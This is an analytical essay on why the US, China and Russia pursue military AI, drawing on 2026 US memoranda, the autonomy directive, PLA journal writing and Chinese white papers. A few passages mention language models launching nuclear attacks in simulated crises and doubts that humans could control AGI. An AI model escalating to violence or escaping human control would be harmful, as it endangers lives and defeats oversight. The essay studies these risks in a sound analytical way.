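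Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare inspecting AI with inspecting missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI system will do, and researchers' attempts to read the inner workings of neural networks are not yet conclusive enough to satisfy a suspicious rival. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. Fujimoto and Benz still think nuclear arms control is the best available guide because it is the longest record of hostile great powers checking on each other.

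The missile gap is probably a better guide to AI than the later decades of the Cold War, when arsenals were better verified. Between 1957 and 1961, American analysts could not see the Soviet missile force, so they estimated it from Soviet boasts and their knowledge of what Soviet engineers might achieve. Analysts of Chinese, Russian or American military AI are in much the same position, with no foreseeable equivalent of the Corona satellites that photographed Soviet missile sites.

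### Judging a rival before the archives open

The Advisory Board suggested a way to decide what to do when nobody knows a rival's motive. It thought analysts in 1984 should have presented three explanations of Soviet behaviour instead of one. Moscow might have been spreading propaganda to stop the new American missiles, rival factions in the Kremlin might have been exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, or Soviet leaders might really have feared an attack. For each, analysts should have estimated how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it.

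Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the fear is genuine. Ignoring a genuine fear does 100 units of harm, because it might lead to war, while respecting a fake one does 5. The expected harm is then 20 from ignoring the fear and 4 from respecting it, so a government should act as if the fear were real even though it is probably fake. But if respecting the fear meant cancelling an important weapon, the harm from respecting a fake one might be 50 instead of 5. The expected harm from respecting the fear would then rise to 40, and ignoring it would be better.

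This answers part of an objection that President Reagan reportedly made at the time. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which Americans couldn't let bother them, or faking fear to intimidate the West, which deserved even less attention. A government that rewards every display of fear will see more of them. But announcing an exercise in advance, leaving out the dummy warheads or keeping a telephone line open gives a faker little of value, which is why such confidence-building measures survived long periods of hostility. Reagan himself seems to have moved toward reassurance. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack them.

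Larger concessions need better evidence of a rival's motives, and the German case suggests looking at how the rival responds to earlier ones. Hitler's demands grew after other governments met them, and they spread to land where few Germans lived. A state that wanted only security would have had less reason to make such demands. British leaders could see this pattern by March 1939 without secret documents, but by then the Czech defences and arms factories were in German hands. A government that tests a rival's motives through concessions should therefore start by conceding things it can do without.

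## American strategy documents and official statements

Outsiders cannot read governments' secret files on military AI, but the American government explains itself in public more than most. The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and launched it in February 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). The Pentagon warned in the strategy that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode America's technological advantages, and promised that the United States would lead in military ethics and AI safety.

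The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, gave much the same reason in its 2021 final report. The commission thought China might overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it did not expect Russia or China to comply, but it wanted Washington to affirm publicly that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Both texts express a fear of falling behind, along with some worry about the technology itself.

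### The January 2026 memorandum

The current strategy is a six-page memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026), which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued on January 9, 2026. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the memorandum as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day.

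Hegseth argued that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade and that "this transformation is a race". He said the United States already leads its adversaries and must build on that lead to make its soldiers "more lethal and efficient". In the public text, he did not identify these adversaries or mention China or Russia, and he attributed the pace of the race to innovation by American companies rather than to anything a foreign army has done.

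Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show the rest of the department how fast to go:

- *Swarm Forge* puts elite combat units together with technologists to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- *Agent Network* develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
- *Ender's Foundry* builds simulations, so that American forces "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries".
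- *Open Arsenal* aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- *Project Grant* is meant to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- *GenAI.mil* gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff.
- *Enterprise Agents* automates office work.

The last two would make sense for any very large employer. Project Grant is the strangest of the seven, and the only place where Hegseth mentions deterrence. "Dynamic pressure" could mean moving forces unpredictably so that an enemy never finds a good moment to attack. It could also mean pushing a rival and measuring how it reacts, which is closer to coercion and could start a spiral if the rival is frightened. One line isn't enough to tell which he meant.

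The memorandum also makes the motives behind later AI purchases harder to judge. Hegseth told every service and regional command to name at least three AI projects within 30 days, and told the Pentagon's AI office to rank them by speed and impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A general who buys AI after January 2026 may therefore be following these orders, regardless of his or her views on China.

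### Speed, alignment and human judgment

The sentence in the memorandum most relevant to loss of control is Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling officers to use systems that may not do quite what they want, because waiting is more dangerous. But managers also use "alignment" to mean agreement among offices, and the surrounding paragraph is about adoption rates and cycle times. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have meant only that projects should go ahead before everyone has agreed to them.

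His other instructions reduce caution on either reading. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles to rapid fielding. He told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

Hegseth did not estimate the risk of delay or the risk of imperfect alignment, and which is greater should depend on the project. The memorandum applies the same rule to a program that drafts travel orders and an agent that plans air strikes. A clerk can fix a mistake in travel orders, but a mistake in planning an air strike may kill people before anybody notices.

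The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is meant to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. Besides setting a standard for human judgment and requiring senior reviews, it requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask its operator for instructions. People must also be able to switch off an AI system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

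The directive has large gaps, though. It does not apply to cyber weapons. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt from senior review, provided they target objects rather than people. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably have qualified for that exemption. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive makes officials slow down and take responsibility, but they can still build any weapon they decide a rival has made necessary.

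The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. Congress has also legislated on notification when officials waive the directive, in a provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

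The January memorandum and the 2023 directive would be hard to follow together for an AI-controlled weapon. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The directive requires an approved autonomous weapon to repeat both senior reviews if its algorithms change enough to fall outside the original approval. A weapon that received a new model every month could need a dozen rounds of review a year. Reviewers would have to finish each round within weeks or decide that a new model isn't a substantial change. The conflict is less direct for decision-support software, because a program that only recommends targets to an officer may not count as an autonomous weapon.

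Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's June order as a shift in priority from careful governance to rapid adoption. That fairly describes the order's tone, but the order is more cautious than Hegseth's memorandum. Trump told agencies to ensure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. An agency that took this definition seriously would be guarding against loss of control over systems in the sense used here.

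But much of the order's language about control concerns companies. It requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, so it treats a supplier switching off its product as a danger comparable to an enemy sabotaging it. A company's ability to shut down a misbehaving model might sometimes be a safety feature, and the order would remove that safeguard unless the government could shut the model down itself.

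### The reasons officials give

The reasons in the two memoranda fall under four headings.

| Reason | Hegseth, January 2026 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | One mention, under Project Grant | The word does not appear |
| Dominance | In the heading and five more times | A "decisive and enduring AI advantage" |
| Efficiency | More efficient soldiers, automated office work | Precise strikes that harm fewer civilians |
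| Fear of falling behind | Moving too slowly is the greater risk | Competitors are deploying AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" |

Efficiency is the least alarming of these reasons and probably explains much of the activity. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth on AI's "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency". Cost also matters in combat. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that includes "winning the cost exchange" in the mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. This means destroying the enemy's weapons for less than they cost, which an aggressor would want as much as a defender.

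Trump and Hegseth both say that the United States is ahead, so the fear of falling behind needs explaining. A country with a comfortable lead should be able to give up some of that lead for testing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leading team does this when it knows how far ahead it is.

Part of the explanation may be that America leads in AI models but lags in putting them to military use. CSIS researchers argue that Ukraine and Russia are ahead in software that coordinates large numbers of drones. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the army, told senators that Delta now connects every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in one network, while American services are still building separate systems. The CSIS researchers conclude that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia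 learns every time it uses autonomous weapons in combat. This fear is specific and believable. It is a reason to experiment on American training grounds, as the researchers recommend, but a much weaker reason to skip tests.

Trump put the case for racing more simply on September 13, 2026, when a reporter at his resort in Ireland asked whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there should be some regulation, but blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen". He was talking about AI in general, but the remark is still useful evidence because he answered on the spot.

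In one conversation, Trump expressed the beliefs that the winner takes everything and that catastrophe is unlikely. In the mathematical models, these are the two beliefs that most favour racing. A president who holds them will race whether he is greedy or frightened, so his remark is a better explanation of American policy than of American motives.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", and he also said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. He proposed a meeting with industry leaders but did not say what should happen if the guardrails reduced that edge.

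### Whether "dominance" shows ambition or fear

A government can seek dominance for safety as well as out of ambition. In John Mearsheimer's theory, a great power is safest when it is far stronger than all others, so a government motivated only by fear would also use the word "dominance".

A state that wanted only security could name some change in its rivals' behaviour that would let it slow down, such as accepting limits that inspectors could verify. Hegseth named no such change and expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future". Trump wanted an enduring advantage that would hold "against any and all adversaries". This is some evidence of ambition, but not strong evidence, because a government wouldn't normally use an order to its own officials to make an offer to Beijing.

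American officials also use the word "dominance" so freely that an analyst can't learn much from any one use of it. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Troy Meink, the secretary of the air force, calls the strategy essential to the "air and space dominance our nation expects and deserves". One of the Pentagon's drone-buying programmes is called Drone Dominance. The executive order that Hegseth quotes calls for AI dominance for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", which covers nearly everything a government might want.

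Hostile intent, as used here, also requires that the state mean to take something from others. The two memoranda contain no territorial claims and no demands that AI superiority would help enforce. On these texts alone, it seems most likely that American officials value being first both for its own sake and because they think it makes the country safe, and that they have never had to choose between the two.

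None of this would reassure a Chinese planner, who has to consider what the United States could do with a decisive and enduring advantage. American officials would assume the worst if a Chinese order used the same wording.

### The argument that a lead prevents war

American officials answer such worries by saying that American superiority keeps the peace. Trump's National Security Strategy of late 2025 calls strength the best deterrent. On Taiwan, it makes deterring a conflict a priority, ideally by preserving military overmatch. Overmatch is a margin of superiority large enough that an enemy expects to lose, and Trump used the word twice in his June memorandum on AI. The AI documents rarely use the word "deterrence," which is a little misleading, because officials may think of dominance as a form of deterrence.

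The argument is a good one against a rival that would attack if it expected to win. If China's leaders want Taiwan and believe that American drones would sink their invasion fleet, they have a reason to wait. But to deter an invasion, the defenders only need to make it likely to fail. Superiority beyond that point adds little to deterrence and gives the rival more reason to fear for its forces and government. Officials can fairly answer that nobody knows where the point lies, and that too much strength is better than too little. But that answer would justify any amount of superiority, and a rival that reasons the same way will never stop arming either.

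A lead in AI has two further weaknesses as a deterrent. Software is hard to observe, so a rival may underestimate the lead or panic over one that doesn't exist. A lead that is supposed to be permanent also gives a rival another reason for preventive war. An advantage that left China confident of its own survival would be less likely to provoke such a war than the one Trump describes.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an August 2025 essay, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the idea that speed brings security. He argues that governments have come to believe they must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on false promises. The first is a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards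 gains only a few months' advantage. The second is faster innovation, though clear rules can help companies by telling them what they are liable for.

Abiri thinks deregulation damages security, the last of the promised benefits, in the short, medium and long term. It first gives adversaries better tools for propaganda and deception, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually leads to AI systems that nobody can control. Each country's haste also endangers the others, so all of them end up less safe.

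Abiri's point about short leads is persuasive for AI models, which rivals can copy or steal, but weaker for armed forces, because soldiers need years to learn to fight with new equipment. Hegseth also claims that operational data from two decades of American wars gives the United States an advantage that a rival can't download. The essay is mainly about rules for civilian AI, and a country could regulate its companies strictly while its army rushed to adopt AI, or the reverse. The argument applies best to general-purpose models, which civilians and soldiers now share. If a laboratory releases a model with dangerous faults and the Pentagon installs it 30 days later, the military's copy will have the same faults.

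### Technology companies and the race

Companies that sell AI benefit when their country believes it must buy more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued in April 2026 that technology companies have promoted the story of a race with China. If so, some of the fear in American documents may have come from these companies rather than from observation of the Chinese army.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the 2021 commission, whose members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose the same four companies to compete for cloud-computing work worth up to $9 billion. But they were among the few American firms able to do the work, and a commission on AI needed people from the industry, so the overlap proves little about anyone's sincerity. Hegseth's demand for the latest models within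 30 days of release also serves the interests of the firms that release them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the January strategy as deliberately bringing together military modernisation and economic competitiveness.

In 2026, the Pentagon pushed one of its suppliers toward military AI. Hegseth ordered that Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

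Trump's remark in Ireland supports the same conclusion. The day before, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. If companies dictated American policy, a request from three of the most prominent executives should have had some effect. Trump responded by citing China. He may have noticed that a company can ask for a slowdown without slowing down itself. But more likely, the idea of an AI race with China no longer depends on the companies that helped spread it. Politicians now believe it or find it useful, and the executives can't easily persuade them to drop it.

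### How far public documents reveal motives

The January memorandum has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his own memorandum. The documents may therefore omit China only because officials discussed it elsewhere. Officials also leave out what all their readers already assume, and most people in the Pentagon already know that the armed forces exist to deter attacks.

An order to subordinates is still better evidence than a speech. Hegseth set deadlines, named the officials responsible and demanded monthly reports, which is more effort than a public performance would need. The orders show that he wanted speed but not why, since he would have given much the same orders to prepare for a Chinese attack, to prepare an American one or to modernise a slow bureaucracy.

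Public texts are more informative when analysts compare them over time. In the Department of Defense's 2023 press release *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, officials claimed leadership in safety as well as deployment. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum does not contain the word "safety". China's aims had probably not changed much, but a new administration had taken office, which suggests that domestic politics affects how the government ranks its fears. AI had also become far more capable, so politics can't be the whole explanation.

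Analysts can also check whether a government staffs the work it says it values. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April, and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had prioritized other work, including guidance on generative AI. The meetings stopped while Joe Biden was still president, so Hegseth's impatience doesn't fully explain the neglect. The Pentagon could easily afford seven more salaries, and a government that feared its own systems as much as it feared falling behind would probably have paid them.

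## Chinese and Russian statements and military writings

China and Russia have no equivalent of the auditors and senators who publicly examine the Pentagon's AI plans. Outsiders trying to judge why the two governments want military AI therefore depend on what officials tell foreigners and what officers write for one another. Censors control both, but officers writing for colleagues have less reason to hide a weapon's faults, since their readers may have to use it.

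### China's idea of intelligentized warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the military high command, summed up the PLA's modernisation as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain the three steps in a RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. An army mechanizes by acquiring modern weapons in large numbers, and informatizes by connecting them and collecting their data. It intelligentizes by using AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. For example, a mechanized navy has modern destroyers, and an informatized one has destroyers that share radar data. In an intelligentized fleet, software would pick out the dangerous contacts and propose which ship should fire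 at each.

Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's CSET, points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and keeps its definitions vague on purpose. In its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, China told the PLA to speed up all three steps together. The party repeated that instruction in its proposals for the current plan, for 2026 to 2030. It also called for faster work on unmanned and intelligent forces and on ways to counter them, so the planners evidently expect to face such forces as well as field them.

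According to Brookings (2020), Chinese officials warned of technological surprise and a "growing technological generation gap" in their defence white paper of July 2019. The Hoover Institution suggests that the first American steps toward a national AI strategy heightened China's worry about falling behind. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American alarm about China's rise then strengthened calls for an American strategy. This resembles the action and reaction in Richardson's equation, with published plans in place of weapons.

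### What Beijing tells other governments

In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged governments to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI and to prevent "the deepening of strategic miscalculation". It also urged them never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and to avoid fielding dangerous technologies too early. The ministry said people should be able to suspend the relevant weapons at any time.

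The ministry thus expressed worry about losing control of both events and systems. But it didn't define which weapons were "relevant" and offered no inspections. A country that believes it is behind also gains from a rule against absolute advantage, whatever its motives. The ministry's call to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology served another Chinese interest, since American restrictions on technology sales are one such barrier.

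*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, is more combative. It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". It promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but says in the same sentence that China is advancing its "military intelligence" (evidently meaning intelligentization, not spying) in line with global military trends and its own security needs. A state that arms because others are arming is taking part in an arms race as Richardson described it, even if it denies doing so.

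Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as an attempt to shape the rules for new technologies while contesting American behaviour. A government with that aim has good reason to sound peaceful. In the section on nuclear weapons, the officials argued that openness about "intentions and policies" currently matters most, and presented China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of it. This favours the kind of openness that does least to build trust, because a statement of good intentions is the opposite of a costly signal. China does have a respectable reason to disclose its policies rather than the size of its arsenal, since a country with fewer weapons may fear that revealing too much would help an enemy destroy them.

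Beijing also uses the fear of uncontrolled AI to criticise Washington. On March 11, 2026, China's defence ministry warned that relying too heavily on AI in lethal decisions could weaken accountability. It was answering a question about the Pentagon's dispute with technology companies and reports that American forces had used AI in operations related to Venezuela and Iran. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) calls this criticism hypocritical because the PLA is pursuing the same capabilities. The charge is partly fair, but the PLA commentaries it describes also insist on human supervision, so the ministry's warning is consistent with what PLA officers write.

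### What Chinese officers tell one another

Two large studies show what Chinese military specialists write for domestic readers. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in technical journals and in newspapers such as *PLA Daily*. The reasons in these writings only partly match the official ones.

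| Reason | Official papers | Military and defence authors |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The 2025 white paper does not give it as a reason for military AI | Two PLA authors doubt that advanced AI would deter much unless it could fire without permission |
| Dominance | China rejects hegemony and "absolute" advantage | AI offers a chance to overtake the United States |
| Efficiency | The "practical needs of national defense" | Faster strikes, automated warehouses, help for weak commanders |
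| Fear of falling behind | A "generation gap", in 2019 | Most authors in Bresnick's study think the United States is ahead |

The biggest difference is the hope of overtaking the United States. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. A Chinese think-tank scholar explained the reasoning to Gregory Allen, an American analyst who was researching CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). The scholar said the United States would spend too much on maintaining its existing systems and too little on the new ones that could make them obsolete. China has fewer aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft to protect, so it should find it easier to switch. Allen gave the example of China's investment in cheap, long-range unmanned submarines that could threaten American carriers.

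Some PLA authors want to do more than catch up. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 of creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries", presumably in China's favor. In 2019, Chinese officials had treated a generation gap as a danger.

This ambition, like the American talk of dominance, is not very informative. Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, is more candid than either government in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. He writes that both countries fear falling behind and that neither is "motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo". In his view, both want to use the technology to bring about changes that favour them, though he doesn't say which changes China wants. The admission is notable coming from a scholar in Beijing, because China officially describes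 its defence policy as purely defensive.

Much of the writing concerns ordinary military work. PLA researchers hope that AI will predict when equipment will fail, and Wang and colleagues found many reports in which local army, navy and air force units say they use it to run warehouses. PLA authors are most excited about faster decisions in combat and teams of cooperating machines, but Wang and colleagues found concepts for these uses and no evidence that the PLA had put them into practice.

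PLA leaders also want AI because they distrust their officers' abilities. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for tasks at which its officers often fail, including judging a situation, understanding what superiors want and handling surprises. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of thousands of PLA requests to suppliers, concludes that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weak officers. AI is attractive partly because China has not fought a war in more than four decades and its commanders lack experience, but the PLA therefore also lacks combat data, which makes AI hard to train. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the armed forces still keep some data on paper.

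Some Chinese military writers also express fear of the United States. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that once a "hegemonic country" widely deploys autonomous weapons, it will have fewer reasons not to intervene in other regions. An American planner could make the same argument about China and its neighbours.

### Taiwan

China says openly that it is willing to use force against Taiwan. A 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if Beijing decides that peaceful unification has become impossible. Beijing considers the island part of China and therefore denies that this would be aggression. But Taiwan has its own government and army, so a plan to force unification on it fits the definition of hostile intent, except that the definition refers to a "state" and Taiwan's statehood is disputed.

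The connection between this aim and AI is mostly an inference by outsiders. Newsweek's *How China Is Using AI To Win Future Wars* (2026) presents Chinese military AI as a way to reduce the American advantage, especially in a war over Taiwan. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines. Such tools would help keep the US Navy away from an invasion, but would also help defend the Chinese coast. Those who have written in *PLA Daily* about using AI to find and strike targets faster include members of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which would handle a war in the Taiwan Strait.

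Still, Taiwan isn't one of the main themes that Bresnick or Wang and colleagues report from the journals. It may still be important, because an engineer improving a program that recognises ships doesn't need to mention where the ships will be, and officers don't publish invasion plans. The 2005 law is better evidence of intent than any article about AI. It predates the PLA's campaign for intelligentization, which suggests that AI didn't create the leaders' desire for Taiwan, although it could make them more confident of taking it.

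### Distrust of AI that commanders can't control

Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met officials, PLA scholars and company executives. Many diplomats and scholars told him privately that AI threatened everyone's security. One official worried that it would "lower the threshold of military action", because states may be more willing to attack when they risk no casualties. Officials also expected more misperception and unintended escalation, because governments had no clear norms for using such systems. One senior PLA scholar supported something like arms control for military robots and cyber weapons, but thought it would be uniquely difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

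In *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019), Allen said that a single anonymous official had told him about a specific scenario of unintended escalation involving a drone. For instance, a navy might shoot down an uncrewed aircraft, thinking this far less serious than killing a pilot, while the drone's owner saw it as an attack like any other.

An incident a few months later suggests that the lack of a crew can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But he had time to change his mind, which he would not have had if software had fired back on its own.

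The officials' concern may not have been sincere, since they were talking to a visiting American and Chinese companies were developing increasingly autonomous weapons at the time. In October 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive at a Chinese arms company, told a conference in Beijing that on future battlegrounds "there will be no people fighting". Allen didn't consider this proof of bad faith, because governments often regret arms races while taking part in them, like players in a stag hunt who would rather cooperate but don't trust each other enough to do it.

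The journals are better evidence because their contributors were not trying to impress foreigners. Many of the writers Bresnick studied thought AI was too hard to explain, predict or control. They feared it would kill civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate an unwanted war, and some thought it risky to use in nuclear command or early warning. Yet they generally favoured building AI weapons because they saw them as China's best chance of winning a future war. To reduce the risks, they proposed better data, common standards and more testing.

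Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation in the later articles. The two studies sampled different kinds of articles, so comparing them doesn't show that the PLA had stopped worrying. Bresnick selected his 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and PLA-affiliated authors wrote only 20 of them. Wang and colleagues drew heavily on journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, which are unlikely to publish essays on accidental war. They suggest that PLA researchers may be uninterested in these dangers, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians.

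In January 2025 *PLA Daily* published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Both authors are from China's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They argued that AGI would reduce some miscalculations but might also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favoured attack, they argued, the best defence would be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas. They also asked whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves, and cited research in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated crises.

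Rong and Hu saw another problem for deterrence. AGI will frighten an enemy much less if commanders don't let it fire weapons, but letting it do so hands decisions about life and death to a machine. They insisted that AI must remain under human control, but they didn't treat its dangers as a reason to stop pursuing it. They listed learning to work with AGI and guarding against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike" as the PLA's first priorities.

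Morris and colleagues describe warnings in more recent PLA commentaries about a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors destroy soldiers' trust in AI advice and undermine their commanders' authority. Much of the distrust in Chinese military writing is similarly practical, since officers don't want a system that fails in battle or makes them look foolish. This fear can lead the PLA to delay an unreliable weapon without any agreement with Washington, because the PLA itself would suffer from the failure. But it gives the PLA no reason to hold back a weapon that works well and frightens everyone else.

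### AI as a danger to party rule

China's leaders also fear that AI could weaken their own power. According to a CSET opinion article, Chinese ideas of AI safety cover social stability as well as technical reliability. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In the 2025 white paper, officials objected to governments that use digital technology to promote "peaceful evolution" or instigate "color revolutions". "Peaceful evolution" is the party's term for Western ideas gradually undermining communist rule. Rong and Hu described a similar military danger, that AI skilled with language could change people's beliefs and so weaken their will to fight.

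Military AI could also disturb the party's control of the army. Zeng, the arms executive, suggested in 2018 that an "AI cluster" might replace a command structure dominated by humans. The party has always insisted on controlling the army, so it has reason to dislike that prospect. But a leader who distrusts his generals may find software appealing because it can't be bribed or drawn into a plot. Xi has purged many senior officers, and in March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three weapons scientists from its roster. One can only guess whether he sees AI as a more obedient substitute.

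There is little sign that fear for party rule has slowed military AI. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", and suggest that officers may assume the systems they receive are already reliable. The party also relies on AI to stay in power. In 2018 Wang Ning, a general in China's paramilitary police, boasted to a conference in Beijing about using AI and face recognition in Xinjiang, where the authorities have persecuted the Uighur minority on a vast scale. So far the party has responded to AI's political risks by controlling the systems' output and ownership, while using the technology more.

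### Censorship, translation and propaganda

Censorship makes a lack of published concern hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of PLA authors worry about losing control of AI. If editors print every reassuring article but only one worried article in five, worried articles will make up about 17% of what appears, and a reader would think the concern was rare. For the same reason, published criticism deserves more weight, particularly when it concerns the PLA's own failings. Criticism of American AI deserves less, because Chinese editors have good reason to print it.

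Propaganda distorts the picture in the other direction. News reports often leave out weaknesses that the party would find inconvenient, and an officer who calls intelligentization essential may only be repeating Xi. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a Chinese text, the military author Chai Shan calls intelligentized air combat the inevitable future of air warfare. A US Air Force think tank translated the text and considered it orthodox, so it is good evidence of the approved opinion but not of what pilots think. American institutions also choose what to translate, and they are more likely to pick an article on a rival's plans for air war than one on spare parts.

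The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence can also mean general-purpose AI, so an instruction to spread useful software through the economy may look in English like a bid for superintelligence. Rong and Hu avoided this ambiguity by using the English abbreviation "AGI". Their English translator, who thinks Western analysts have neglected the article, found no visible follow-up to it in the PLA's later writing. The article is evidence that a respected officer could publish such fears, but not that the high command shares them.

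### Putin on ruling the world

President Vladimir Putin made the best-known Russian statement about AI in a talk to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl on September 1, 2017. He said that AI was the future of all humankind, that it brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it "will become the ruler of the world". He then said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender.

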